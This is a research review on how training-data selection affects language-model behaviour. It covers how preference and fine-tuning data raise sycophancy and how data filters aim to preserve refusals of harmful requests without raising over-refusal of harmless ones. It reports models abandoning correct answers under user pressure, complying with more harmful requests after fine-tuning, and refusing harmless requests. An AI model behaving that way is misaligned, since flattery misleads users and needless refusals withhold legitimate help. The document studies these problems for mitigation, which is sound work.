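Sycophancy is harder to spot in a training set than refusals or unusually long answers, because a response is sycophantic only in relation to what the user believes or wants, and most training prompts contain no mistaken belief to agree with. Ordinary-looking data can still make a model more sycophantic, so developers need to know whether their choice of examples can affect sycophancy.

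### Warmer answers to the same prompts

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote every chatbot response to sound warmer while keeping its content. They then used SFT to train five models, the smallest with 8 billion parameters, on the rewritten conversations. They tested the models with questions about general facts, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In one version of the questions, the user added a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

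When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models'. On the plain questions it was 6.8 points higher, so only about 4 of the 11 points came from the user's belief and the rest came from a general loss of accuracy.

The conversations themselves were not the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations with the responses rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, depending on the test. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a refusal test would not have detected the change. *Nature* published a later version of the study as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

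A quality score that favours friendly answers could make a model more sycophantic in the same way, though probably less than in this experiment, where every response was warm.

### Reversing the labels

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues changed sycophancy while keeping the prompts and responses the same. They studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released its training data and a copy of the model after each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developers trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on about 260,000 pairs of responses. For 125,000 of these pairs, Qwen3-32B, a fairly strong model, wrote the preferred responses, and Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from the same family, wrote the rejected ones.

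In the two-turn test, the model answers a multiple-choice question, and the user then disputes the answer, for instance with "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." Blank and colleagues used 11 such challenges with 1,000 fairly easy questions, which all 49 models in the study had answered correctly. The rate of sycophantic agreement is the share of these correct answers that a model abandons. In a side experiment, they added six challenges in which the user names a wrong option. The table shows both rates in percent.

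| Further training after SFT | User only disputes the answer | User names a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 97.5 |
| DPO on all the preference data | 31.6 | 96.7 |
| DPO on pairs from one strong and one weak model | 38.1 | 98.7 |
| DPO on the same pairs with labels reversed | 0.6 | 81.7 |
| DPO on pairs from a pool of 23 models | 21.1 | 97.0 |
| SFT on the preferred responses only | 21.3 | 98.2 |

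With the original labels, the pairs from the strong and weak models raised the main rate to 38.1%, or 35% according to the paper's text. With the labels reversed, so that DPO favoured the small model's responses, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both versions used the same prompts and responses, so the variety of the prompts cannot explain the difference, and a measure of diversity could distinguish the versions only if it took the labels into account.

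Reversing the labels is not a practical remedy. The resulting model scored 39.3% on the full set of knowledge questions, compared with 57.7% for the model trained on the original labels, partly because it often reached the length limit before answering. It also gave in to most challenges that named a wrong option.

### Why the choice of teachers matters

Blank and colleagues attribute the difference to the two models that wrote the responses, which they call teachers. On the main test, Qwen3-32B abandons 13.6% of its correct answers and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. DPO implicitly gives each response y the reward

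reward = β × ln(probability of y under the trained model / probability of y before DPO),

where β is a constant, and training widens the gap in reward between preferred and rejected responses. If teacher C wrote every preferred response and teacher R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

ln(probability that C writes y / probability that R writes y).

Training therefore pushes the model in whatever direction the teachers differ, even where the difference has nothing to do with quality. Blank and colleagues approximate the part that concerns sycophancy with

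predictor = ln(sycophancy rate of C / sycophancy rate of R).

It is zero for two equally sycophantic teachers, about 3.1 for the original Qwen pair, and about −3.1 with the labels reversed. The approximation assumes that differences learned from ordinary prompts carry over to conversations in which a user disputes an answer, which are rare in the data.

The predictor was tested on 15 new models trained on responses from different pairs of teachers, with both teachers in each pair from the same family. It accounted for 76% of the variation in the models' sycophancy (R² = 0.76).

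However, this fit depends heavily on the smallest Qwen model. It appears in six of the 16 pairs in the results table, and those six have all the extreme values of the predictor. For the other ten pairs, the R² calculated from the published rates is only about 0.2.

The teachers' own sycophancy predicts the wrong result for one pair. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B (5.3% against 6.7%), yet preferring its responses raised the trained model's rate to 24.5%, while preferring those of Qwen3-4B lowered it to 6.6%. The size of the preferred teacher would have been a better guide here. For the OLMo 2 models, sycophancy was the better guide, because the larger model is less sycophantic and preferring its responses gave the lower rate (11.9% against 17.9%). The teachers' sycophancy probably matters, but strong and weak models differ in other ways that may matter too.

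The teachers' ranking also depends on the test. When the user names a wrong option, Qwen3-32B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3-0.6B (54.0% against 59.1%). A developer who tested the teachers only this way would not have expected the pair to cause problems.

### Looking for the examples responsible

Blank and colleagues looked for a small number of sycophantic examples that could have caused the increase, and that a selector could leave out, but found none. Only 4% of the preference data consists of multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects the model on a matter of fact in only 11 of those. None shows a model giving up a correct answer under pressure.

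They also had a language model rate how strongly each response endorsed the user's stated position. The ratings showed agreement in 5.9% of the preferred responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair accepted a false premise, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time. The trained model became more sycophantic even though the labels favoured correcting the user.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) support this finding in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a report from the interpretability company Goodfire. Their own automated judge marked fewer than 1% of the pairs as sycophantic, and more of the marked responses were rejected than preferred. They examined the same preference data, so this result confirms the labelling but doesn't add evidence from a second dataset.

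Examples might also contribute to sycophancy without looking sycophantic, so Blank and colleagues tried a filter based on the model's internal activations. They measured how DPO had changed the activations on the test questions, then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between the two responses matched that change. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs did not reduce sycophancy, although earlier researchers had used the same method to reduce a different unwanted behaviour by 63% after removing 30,000 pairs. Fel and colleagues measured the sycophancy direction differently, and removing 30,000 pairs produced a small but statistically significant reduction in sycophancy.

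Choosing examples to increase sycophancy also had little effect. Blank and colleagues wrote an instruction telling the model to yield to social pressure, then scored each pair of responses by how much the instruction raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made models at most 3 points more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs, and with OLMo 3's own training settings there was no difference. The same method worked on an older preference dataset, so the method does not explain the weak result here.

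Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across a very large number of examples, each contributing a little. The results of training on random subsets of the pairs from the strong and weak models are consistent with this. The rate of sycophantic agreement rose steadily from 14.3% with 10,000 pairs to 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000. The last figure is about the same as for the full preference data, so a developer could discard over 70% of that data and still get about as much sycophancy.

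That does not hold for every way of discarding 70%, because choosing by source made a large difference in this dataset, while choosing individual examples made almost none. All 75,000 pairs came from the strong and weak models. Discarding every pair from those two models and keeping those from the pool of 23 would have lowered the rate to about 21%. Training on only 10,000 pairs raised the rate by just 1.8 points, but the model also learned less of what the preference data was meant to teach.

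### Two teachers or many

The pool of 23 open models, which vary in size and ability, supplied another 125,000 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the preferred responses. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate of sycophantic agreement by 8.6 points, less than half of the 19.1-point rise from the full preference data. Training on the pairs from one strong and one weak model raised it more than the full data did.

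A semantic selector does not measure diversity in who wrote the responses, which can vary independently of topic coverage. For example, a dataset can cover every topic with answers from a single model.

Blank and colleagues found the same pattern with Tülu 3, where they could hold the prompts fixed. Training on the developers' preference pairs, which came from many models, lowered the sycophancy rate from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues instead trained on pairs of answers to the same prompts from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

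Blank and colleagues explain this by averaging. Capable models often write better answers and are often more sycophantic, so a judge looking for quality will still favour somewhat sycophantic teachers. But preferred responses from many teachers are less likely to be as sycophantic on average as those from one badly chosen model. When they averaged the teachers' sycophancy rates, weighting each by its number of pairs, the data from the 23 models fitted the same trend as the single pairs.

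If this is right, variety only protects against an unlucky choice of teacher. A varied pool in which the preferred models were all much more sycophantic than the rejected ones would presumably do as much harm as a single pair of teachers with the same gap. Variety could also help in a way the study did not test. Two fixed teachers differ in the same ways in every preference pair, whereas the differences among 23 models may partly cancel out.

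The datasets differ in more than the number of teachers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. The gap in ability between the preferred and rejected models was probably larger for the Qwen pair. The labelling also differed. GPT-4.1 judged the responses from the pool, while the larger model's response was always the preferred one in the Qwen pairs. A fair test would compare one pair of teachers with many pairs that have the same average sycophancy and gap in ability.

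### Before preference optimisation

These experiments mostly concern preference optimisation. Six other methods of training on preference pairs produced rates of 32% to 45%, at or above the rate for DPO. SFT on only the preferred responses raised the rate from 12.5% to 21.3%, less than half the increase from DPO. This increase is still sizeable for data with no visible examples of the behaviour, and shows that imitation alone can make a model more sycophantic.

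Yang and colleagues argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy is present before preference optimisation, because their models' sycophancy scores after SFT were at least 92% of those after preference optimisation. In their test of one of these models, OLMo 3 7B, DPO raised the rate of abandoning correct answers only from 60.5% to 63.8%, whereas Blank and colleagues found a rise from 12.5% to 31.6% between the same two released versions.

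Differences between the tests can explain most of this conflict. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the user always proposes a specific wrong answer, sometimes with a claim of expertise or an invented citation. In the main test by Blank and colleagues, the user only disputes the answer. When Blank and colleagues had the user name a wrong option, the rate was 97.5% after SFT and 96.7% after DPO, so they too found no increase. After SFT, OLMo 3 already accepted almost any option the user offered, which left little room for DPO to raise the rate. DPO made the model more likely to abandon an answer even when the user offered no alternative.

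Whether a challenge names an option affects the claim that DPO made OLMo 3 more sycophantic, which holds for only one of the two kinds of challenge. Blank and colleagues write that naming an option does not affect their findings, because it mostly preserves the ranking of the models. The two research teams agree that DPO made Tülu 3 slightly less likely to abandon correct answers.

The 92% figure is the ratio of Tülu 3's score after SFT, 84.8%, to its score after DPO, 92.0%, on the test of political and philosophical opinions. A model that ignored the user's view would agree with it about half the time, and measured from 50%, the ratio is 83%. A high score after SFT also doesn't mean that SFT caused it, since OLMo 3 abandoned 78.4% of its correct answers before SFT. OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came in a final stage of reinforcement learning after DPO.

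SFT seems more clearly responsible for flattery and face-saving. On the social test, which uses requests for personal advice and accounts of disputes, OLMo 3's score rose from 52.9% to 83.9% during SFT, and that of SmolLM3, a smaller open model, rose from 41.2% to 76.6%. Preference optimisation then changed the score by no more than 4 points in any of the three families. The exact size of the increases during SFT is uncertain, as it was for Tülu 3, but people selecting SFT data have more reason to be concerned about this form of sycophancy than any other.

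*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted a direction associated with sycophancy from the activations of a base model early in pre-training. Adding this direction to the activations of a DPO-trained version of OLMo 3 raised its judged sycophancy by 16 points. The result suggests that an internal representation of sycophancy forms early in pre-training, though a model can represent a trait without displaying it.

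Yang and colleagues used a similar direction to score the training data. The average SFT example scored about as high as the average preference example, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, depending on the model family. In each family, the four highest-scoring datasets all came from SFT. Datasets built around invented personas tended to score high, as did text with words like "pleased" and "glad", while dry factual text scored low.

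The measure may therefore partly reflect cheerfulness. That could still be relevant, given the effect of warm responses in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues. But Yang and colleagues did not remove the high-scoring datasets and train again, so they have not shown that those datasets cause sycophancy. The failed filters on OLMo 3's preference data are a reason for caution about such scores. Many SFT responses also came from models already trained with preference optimisation, and those models may have passed on sycophancy they acquired in that training.

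### What a diverse SFT subset could change

None of these researchers compared diversity selectors for SFT, so their results are only indirect evidence about them. The results weaken the argument that a subset covering every region of the pool will also cover its behaviours. If sycophancy comes from small tendencies spread over a whole dataset, a selector has no region of sycophantic examples to represent fairly or to avoid.

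A diffuse signal would also make large drift unlikely. If every part of the pool carries about the same small tendency toward sycophancy, a diverse subset will contain about as much of it as a random subset of the same size. The small change in sycophancy with the diversity selector in the July preprint would be consistent with this. If the tendency does vary so little across the pool, the selector would also be unable to reduce the sycophancy that the pool already produces.

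Drift becomes more likely when a selector changes the share of responses that each model wrote. Suppose one model wrote 80% of a pool and a second, more sycophantic model wrote the other 20%, mostly on unusual topics. A selector that weights clusters equally could raise the second model's share to 50%. The prompts would become more varied, and the trained model would probably become more sycophantic. If the second model were less sycophantic than the first, the same selector would probably reduce sycophancy. Persona datasets could have a similar effect, because their subject matter may well separate them from other data in embedding space and lead a balancing rule to over-represent them.

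The log-ratio predictor would not give the size of such a change, because SFT has no rejected response to contrast with the preferred one. A developer also can't estimate it just by averaging the teachers' rates. After SFT on the preferred responses, OLMo 3 abandoned 21.3% of its correct answers, although the model that wrote about half of those responses abandons only 13.6% of its own.

Researchers could test the effect of source diversity directly by fixing a set of SFT prompts and comparing training on responses from one model with training on responses from several models that have the same average sycophancy as the first. They would then need to test the trained models with users who only dispute an answer, users who propose a wrong one and users who want approval, because the same training data can appear to reduce sycophancy on one of these tests and increase it on another.

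## Selecting on behaviour directly

Developers can measure refusals and sycophancy in the training data rather than relying on semantic diversity to keep them steady. Some selection methods label each response by its behaviour and keep the proportion of each label close to that in the original pool. Others estimate how much training on an example would change a particular behaviour, then remove the most harmful examples or add the most useful ones.

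### Matching the pool's mixture

Alignment-aware selection (AAS) is the selector that Zeng and colleagues designed to keep behaviour steady. It starts from labels for each response's length and structure, refusal, hedging, treatment of the user's premise and subject. It then looks for the subset S, within the budget, with the highest value of

Σ base score + λ × c(S) − ρ × ‖average attributes of S − average attributes of the pool‖².

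The base score can be any measure of an example's usefulness, such as a quality score. The term c(S) rewards coverage of the pool. Zeng and colleagues don't specify a function for it, but facility location would fit. The last term penalises the sum of the squared differences between each label's share of the subset and its share of the pool. This penalty disappears when ρ = 0, and a very large ρ forces the subset to match the pool's shares almost exactly.

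AAS builds the subset greedily. At each step it adds the example with the highest value of

base score + λ × (increase in coverage) − 2ρ × Σ (label's share of S so far − its share of the pool),

where the sum runs over the labels that the example carries.

Suppose 10% of the pool's responses are refusals and three of the first ten picks are refusals. Refusals are 20 percentage points above their share of the pool, and other responses are 20 below. The best remaining refusal has a base score of 0.9, and the best remaining answer has 0.7. With ρ = 1 and no coverage term, the refusal scores 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.5 and the answer scores 0.7 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.1, so AAS adds the answer.

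This rule is stricter than the objective it is meant to maximise. An eleventh example changes the shares only a little. Adding the refusal would raise the squared distance from 0.080 to 0.139, and adding the answer would lower it to 0.060. Under the objective, the refusal would still score higher, at 0.84 against 0.72. The published rule leaves out a factor of 1/(size of S + 1), so the rule and the objective diverge further as the subset grows. The stricter rule probably helps AAS keep the mixture steady, but a value of ρ that suits the objective would be far too large for the rule. The guarantee that greedy selection reaches 63% of the best score covers only the base score and coverage, not the penalty.

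The table shows how three selectors changed the model's behaviour at a 10% budget, compared with random selection.

| Measure | Quality | Diversity | AAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | +3.7 | +1.5 | +3.5 |
| Helpfulness win rate (points) | +6.2 | +2.1 | +6.1 |
| Harmful requests refused (points) | +3.9 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Harmless requests refused (points) | +4.8 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Answer length (tokens) | +23 | +5 | +6 |
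| Truthfulness | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Sycophancy error | +2.1 | +0.7 | +0.5 |

AAS reached a task score of 71.4 with a drift score of 0.13, against 0.36 for the quality selector and 0.19 for the diversity selector. The drift scores are inconsistent with their definition, so the separate changes in refusal, length and sycophancy are a better guide. On these, AAS and the diversity selector did almost equally well. But AAS kept nearly all of the quality selector's gain on tasks, while the diversity selector needed 25% of the pool to reach a similar task score (71.3).

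Zeng and colleagues also added constraints to the quality selector, apparently one at a time. Balancing topics had only a small effect. Balancing style cut verbosity drift from 12.3 to 4.4 and total drift from 0.36 to 0.21. Balancing refusals cut total drift to 0.18 and halved verbosity drift to 6.2, perhaps because cautious responses tend to be long. With all the constraints together, verbosity drift was 3.1. The task score never fell below 71.3.

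Helpfulness fell from 56.2 to 55.5 with the refusal constraint alone but was 56.1 with full AAS. The difference could be chance, or the coverage term may have helped, but the table doesn't test that term separately. It also has no columns for refusal or sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether balancing refusals fixed the quality selector's over-refusal.

AAS preserves the pool's mixture of behaviours, including its faults. If 80% of the responses to false premises in the pool agree with the user, the target for the subset is also 80%. AAS also limits improvements. The quality selector raised refusal of harmful requests by 3.9 points, but AAS lost most of that gain. A developer could replace the pool's average in the formula with a preferred target, such as 20% agreement, though Zeng and colleagues did not test this.

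Another weakness is that AAS matches the share of each label separately. Suppose that 90 of every 100 refusals in the pool answer harmful requests and 10 answer harmless ones. A subset could keep the overall share of refusals and the share of every subject, yet have refusals split evenly between harmful and harmless requests. The penalty would be zero, and the model would learn to refuse harmless requests.

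### Removing examples that weaken refusal

Several research teams have built filters to keep models refusing harmful requests after developers fine-tune them on harmless data. *DataShield* starts from the finding that after such training, a model's activations still clearly separate harmful from harmless requests, even though the model is more compliant. Its filter therefore looks for training examples that increase compliance.

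It takes 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal and a compliant response, and subtracts the average activation for the refusals from the average for the compliant responses. The result is a compliance direction. Each training example then gets

score = (activation for the training response − activation for the model's own response) · compliance direction.

A high score means the example would replace the model's usual response with a more compliant one. Generating the model's own response to every prompt would be slow, so DataShield uses the activation at the end of the prompt instead.

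Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, learn a weight for each example by bilevel optimisation, which nests one optimisation inside another. The inner one trains a model on the weighted examples. The outer one adjusts the weights so that this model fits a separate set of safe responses well:

choose w to minimise the loss of θ(w) on the safe data, where θ(w) minimises Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ on the fine-tuning data.

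Solving this exactly would mean training a new model for every change in the weights. SEAL instead trains two copies of the model side by side, one on both the safe data and the weighted examples, and the other on the weighted examples only. If an example has a loss of 1.4 under the copy trained on both and 1.1 under the other, it probably conflicts with the safe data, so SEAL lowers its weight. Finally, the developer keeps the highest-ranked examples.

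Shen and colleagues report that SEAL raised the win rate over random selection by 8.5% on Llama 3 8B and 9.7% on Merlinite 7B, another open model. A win rate doesn't separate better refusals from better answers, so these figures don't show how over-refusal changed.

*DataShield* includes an independent test of SEAL. For each method, the researchers took 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, removed the 20% that the method ranked riskiest and fine-tuned on the rest. The table shows attack success rates in percent on one set of harmful requests.

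| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | No filter | SEAL | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8 | 23.8 | 16.3 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0 | 61.8 | 42.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0 | 80.5 | 53.8 | 47.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5 | 61.8 | 43.8 | 26.8 |

Both filters helped, but most of the filtered models still complied with far more harmful requests than before fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on a random 80% of the data, so some of the improvement could come from training on less data. The results for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 on Dolly are less reliable, because another filter's figures are identical for the two models on all three safety tests, which suggests a copying error.

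DataShield ranked 10,000 examples in half an hour on one graphics processor, while SEAL took 40 hours on two. But *DataShield* doesn't report the filtered models' helpfulness or over-refusal. The filter probably has side effects, because the examples it ranked as risky in Dolly had longer responses and more often came from open-ended questions and brainstorming. Removing them would shorten the average response and shift the training data towards tasks like classification.

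Reddy and colleagues measured these downsides in *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026). They scored each training example by how closely its gradient matched the gradients of 43,469 known unsafe responses. To save time and storage, they used only the last four blocks of a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. This let them score all 939,343 examples in the Tülu 3 dataset in about an hour on eight processors. They removed the highest-scoring 20% and called the rest SafeTulu.

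They then trained four models on SafeTulu and four on Tülu 3 with a random 20% removed, using three seeds each. The table shows the success rate of an automated attack and the over-refusal rate, both in percent.

| Model | Attack success, random removal | Attack success, SafeTulu | Over-refusal, random removal | Over-refusal, SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 52.0 | 37.0 | 69.7 | 65.1 |
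| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.0 | 30.3 | 61.6 | 67.1 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.0 | 41.3 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7 | 7.0 | 63.8 | 66.5 |

SafeTulu lowered attack success for every model. It also lowered the success of a harder, multi-turn attack by 3 to 6 points. Using a language model to filter texts by safety reduced attack success much less on the three smaller models, presumably because the damaging examples look harmless.

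Over-refusal rose in three of the four models compared with random removal, although only the increase for Llama 3.2 1B is clearly larger than the variation between seeds. Compared with training on all of Tülu 3, over-refusal fell in three of the four, so whether the filter appears to worsen over-refusal depends on the baseline. No score on tests of knowledge, instruction-following, mathematics, code and medicine fell by more than a point compared with training on the full dataset.

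### Adding the refusals a model lacks

Unlike DataShield, by the same team, *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) leaves the task data unchanged and selects which safety examples to mix in. Its premise is that a safety example teaches the model little if the model already refuses the request.

DataRx averages the activations of 100 refusals and of 100 compliant responses to find a centre for each kind. A response's refusal score is its cosine similarity to the refusal centre minus its similarity to the compliance centre, averaged over all layers of the model. The value of a safety example is then

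refusal score of the example's response − refusal score of the model's own response.

In one case, a user asks how to deface Mount Rushmore. The model's own response scores −0.10 and the reference refusal scores 0.14, so the example is worth the difference, 0.24. The model already refuses to answer a question about robbing the Louvre. Its response scores 0.17 and the reference scores 0.15, so adding that example would be pointless.

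Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, including mathematics, translation and medical questions. For every 100 task examples, they added one safety example from one of two public datasets, BeaverTails or Aegis. The table shows the average attack success rate in percent. The column for equal harm categories uses a method Pham and colleagues tested, which selects only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly across categories of harm.

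| Model and safety dataset | No safety examples | Random | Equal harm categories | DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, BeaverTails | 20.2 | 59.2 | 27.9 | 13.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, BeaverTails | 19.1 | 50.1 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| Mistral 7B, BeaverTails | 78.8 | 88.3 | 71.7 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, Aegis | 20.2 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Aegis | 19.1 | 13.8 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B, Aegis | 78.8 | 37.8 | 32.9 | 30.0 |

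Random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe, because that dataset also contains poor responses. Covering its harm categories evenly still left two of them, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, less safe than with no safety examples. DataRx beat equal coverage in every comparison, by 9 to 14 points with BeaverTails but only 1 to 3 with Aegis. Measuring what the model lacks therefore seems most valuable when the safety data is poor.

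The comparison with random selection exaggerates the benefit of this measurement, because DataRx also selects only refusals of harmful requests, while the random sets had no such restriction. In a separate test that better isolates the measurement, Zhang and colleagues chose 100 examples either by the reference response's score alone or by the difference between the two scores. Using the difference lowered attack success in all six combinations of model and dataset, for example from 6.7% to 3.2% for Llama 3 with BeaverTails.

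They also report that task accuracy generally changed by no more than about 2%. But for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, the accuracy figures for DataRx are identical on six of the seven tasks whichever safety dataset supplied the examples, so one set of figures was probably copied from the other. The attack success rate for Llama 3 with BeaverTails also appears as 17.2% in another of the paper's tables. When Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of safety data in the mathematics task, safer models generally refused harmless requests more often.

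### Persona vectors and sycophancy

DataShield's compliance direction resembles the persona vectors introduced in 2025, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. To find the vector for sycophancy, researchers collect sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses from the model and subtract the average activation of the second group from that of the first. They can then score a training example by its projection difference, which is how much further its response lies in that direction than the model's own response does.

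*Concept Influence* (2026) tests such scores as filters for reducing sycophancy. It fine-tunes Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on filtered versions of datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, including one of bad medical advice and one of opinions. In every setting with Qwen, the projection difference reduced sycophancy more than influence functions, an established way to use gradients to estimate a training example's effect. It was the best method on the medical and opinion data. Filters based on a trait direction also beat influence functions on Llama.

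The original Qwen model already gave sycophantic answers about 5% of the time. The researchers suggest this is why subtracting the model's own response helps, since it selects examples that would increase the model's sycophancy and ignores those that only match its existing behaviour.

These datasets were deliberately made bad, which makes filtering easier. Blank and colleagues tried a similar filter on OLMo 3's ordinary preference data, and it failed even after they removed 60,000 pairs. There is still no good evidence that filtering an ordinary SFT pool with persona vectors can reduce sycophancy.

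### Compared with selecting for diversity

All these methods require the developer to decide in advance which behaviour matters. AAS needs a label on every example in the pool for each attribute it should hold steady, though a classifier, a language model or simple rules can supply the labels. DataShield and DataRx need about 100 examples each of refusal and compliance, SEAL needs a set of safe responses, and the gradient filter needs a large set of unsafe ones. A diversity selector needs only an embedding model or a set of topic labels. Some of the preparation can be reused across models. Reddy and colleagues scored their data with one small Qwen model, and the filtered dataset also helped Llama and OLMo models.

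The filters also depend on finding the behaviour in individual examples. For refusal this works fairly well, since removing a fifth of the data reduced the damage in every reliable comparison. But much of it remained, and *DataShield* attributes the rise in compliance to the cumulative effect of all the training examples.

The signal for sycophancy may be too diffuse to filter out of the data. Fel and colleagues had more success changing the training, by penalising the model during preference optimisation for relying on its sycophancy direction. Sycophancy then did not rise, and the model kept the other benefits of training on the same data. Penalising individual answers did not help.

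AAS constrains the totals, so it can work even if no single example has a large effect, but its labels must capture the relevant difference. In OLMo 3's preference data, the preferred responses agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones, yet training made the model more sycophantic. Balancing that data on visible agreement would have changed it very little.

Behaviours that nobody listed can still drift. In the results from Zeng and colleagues, helpfulness and truthfulness have no labels of their own, and AAS changed both about as much as the unconstrained quality selector did. Both improved, truthfulness only slightly, but nothing in the method would have prevented them from getting worse.

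Filters can also shift the mixture in ways their designers did not intend. The gradient filter removed about 40% of the examples, including some refusals, from two collections of safety data. This was twice its average rate, perhaps because these examples deal with the same subjects as the unsafe responses. The enrichment ratio for these collections was therefore about 0.75. The trained models were harder to attack, although a developer who checked only the data would have expected them to be less safe. The filter also removed English conversations from one multilingual collection at 1.46 times that collection's average rate, which could affect how a model handles different languages.

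Unlike AAS, semantic diversity needs no list of behaviours, so it might protect against problems that nobody has thought of. This is an advantage, because AAS protects only against what its labels cover. But the protection from semantic diversity depends on what the embedding model learned. An embedding reflects subject strongly, length to some degree and agreement with the user poorly, so spreading examples over it protects these properties unequally.

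Random selection doesn't need a list of attributes either, and on average it preserves the share of every attribute, including those nobody has named. It would be the better choice if the only aim were to protect against unknown drift. Selecting for diversity therefore needs another justification, such as higher task scores or including rare kinds of example that a small random subset might miss.

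A developer could also combine the approaches using the coverage term already in AAS's formula. Researchers could test this by training models with and without that term and comparing them on behaviours left out of the labels. If coverage protects against drift in those behaviours, the models trained with it should stay closer to the random baseline on them.
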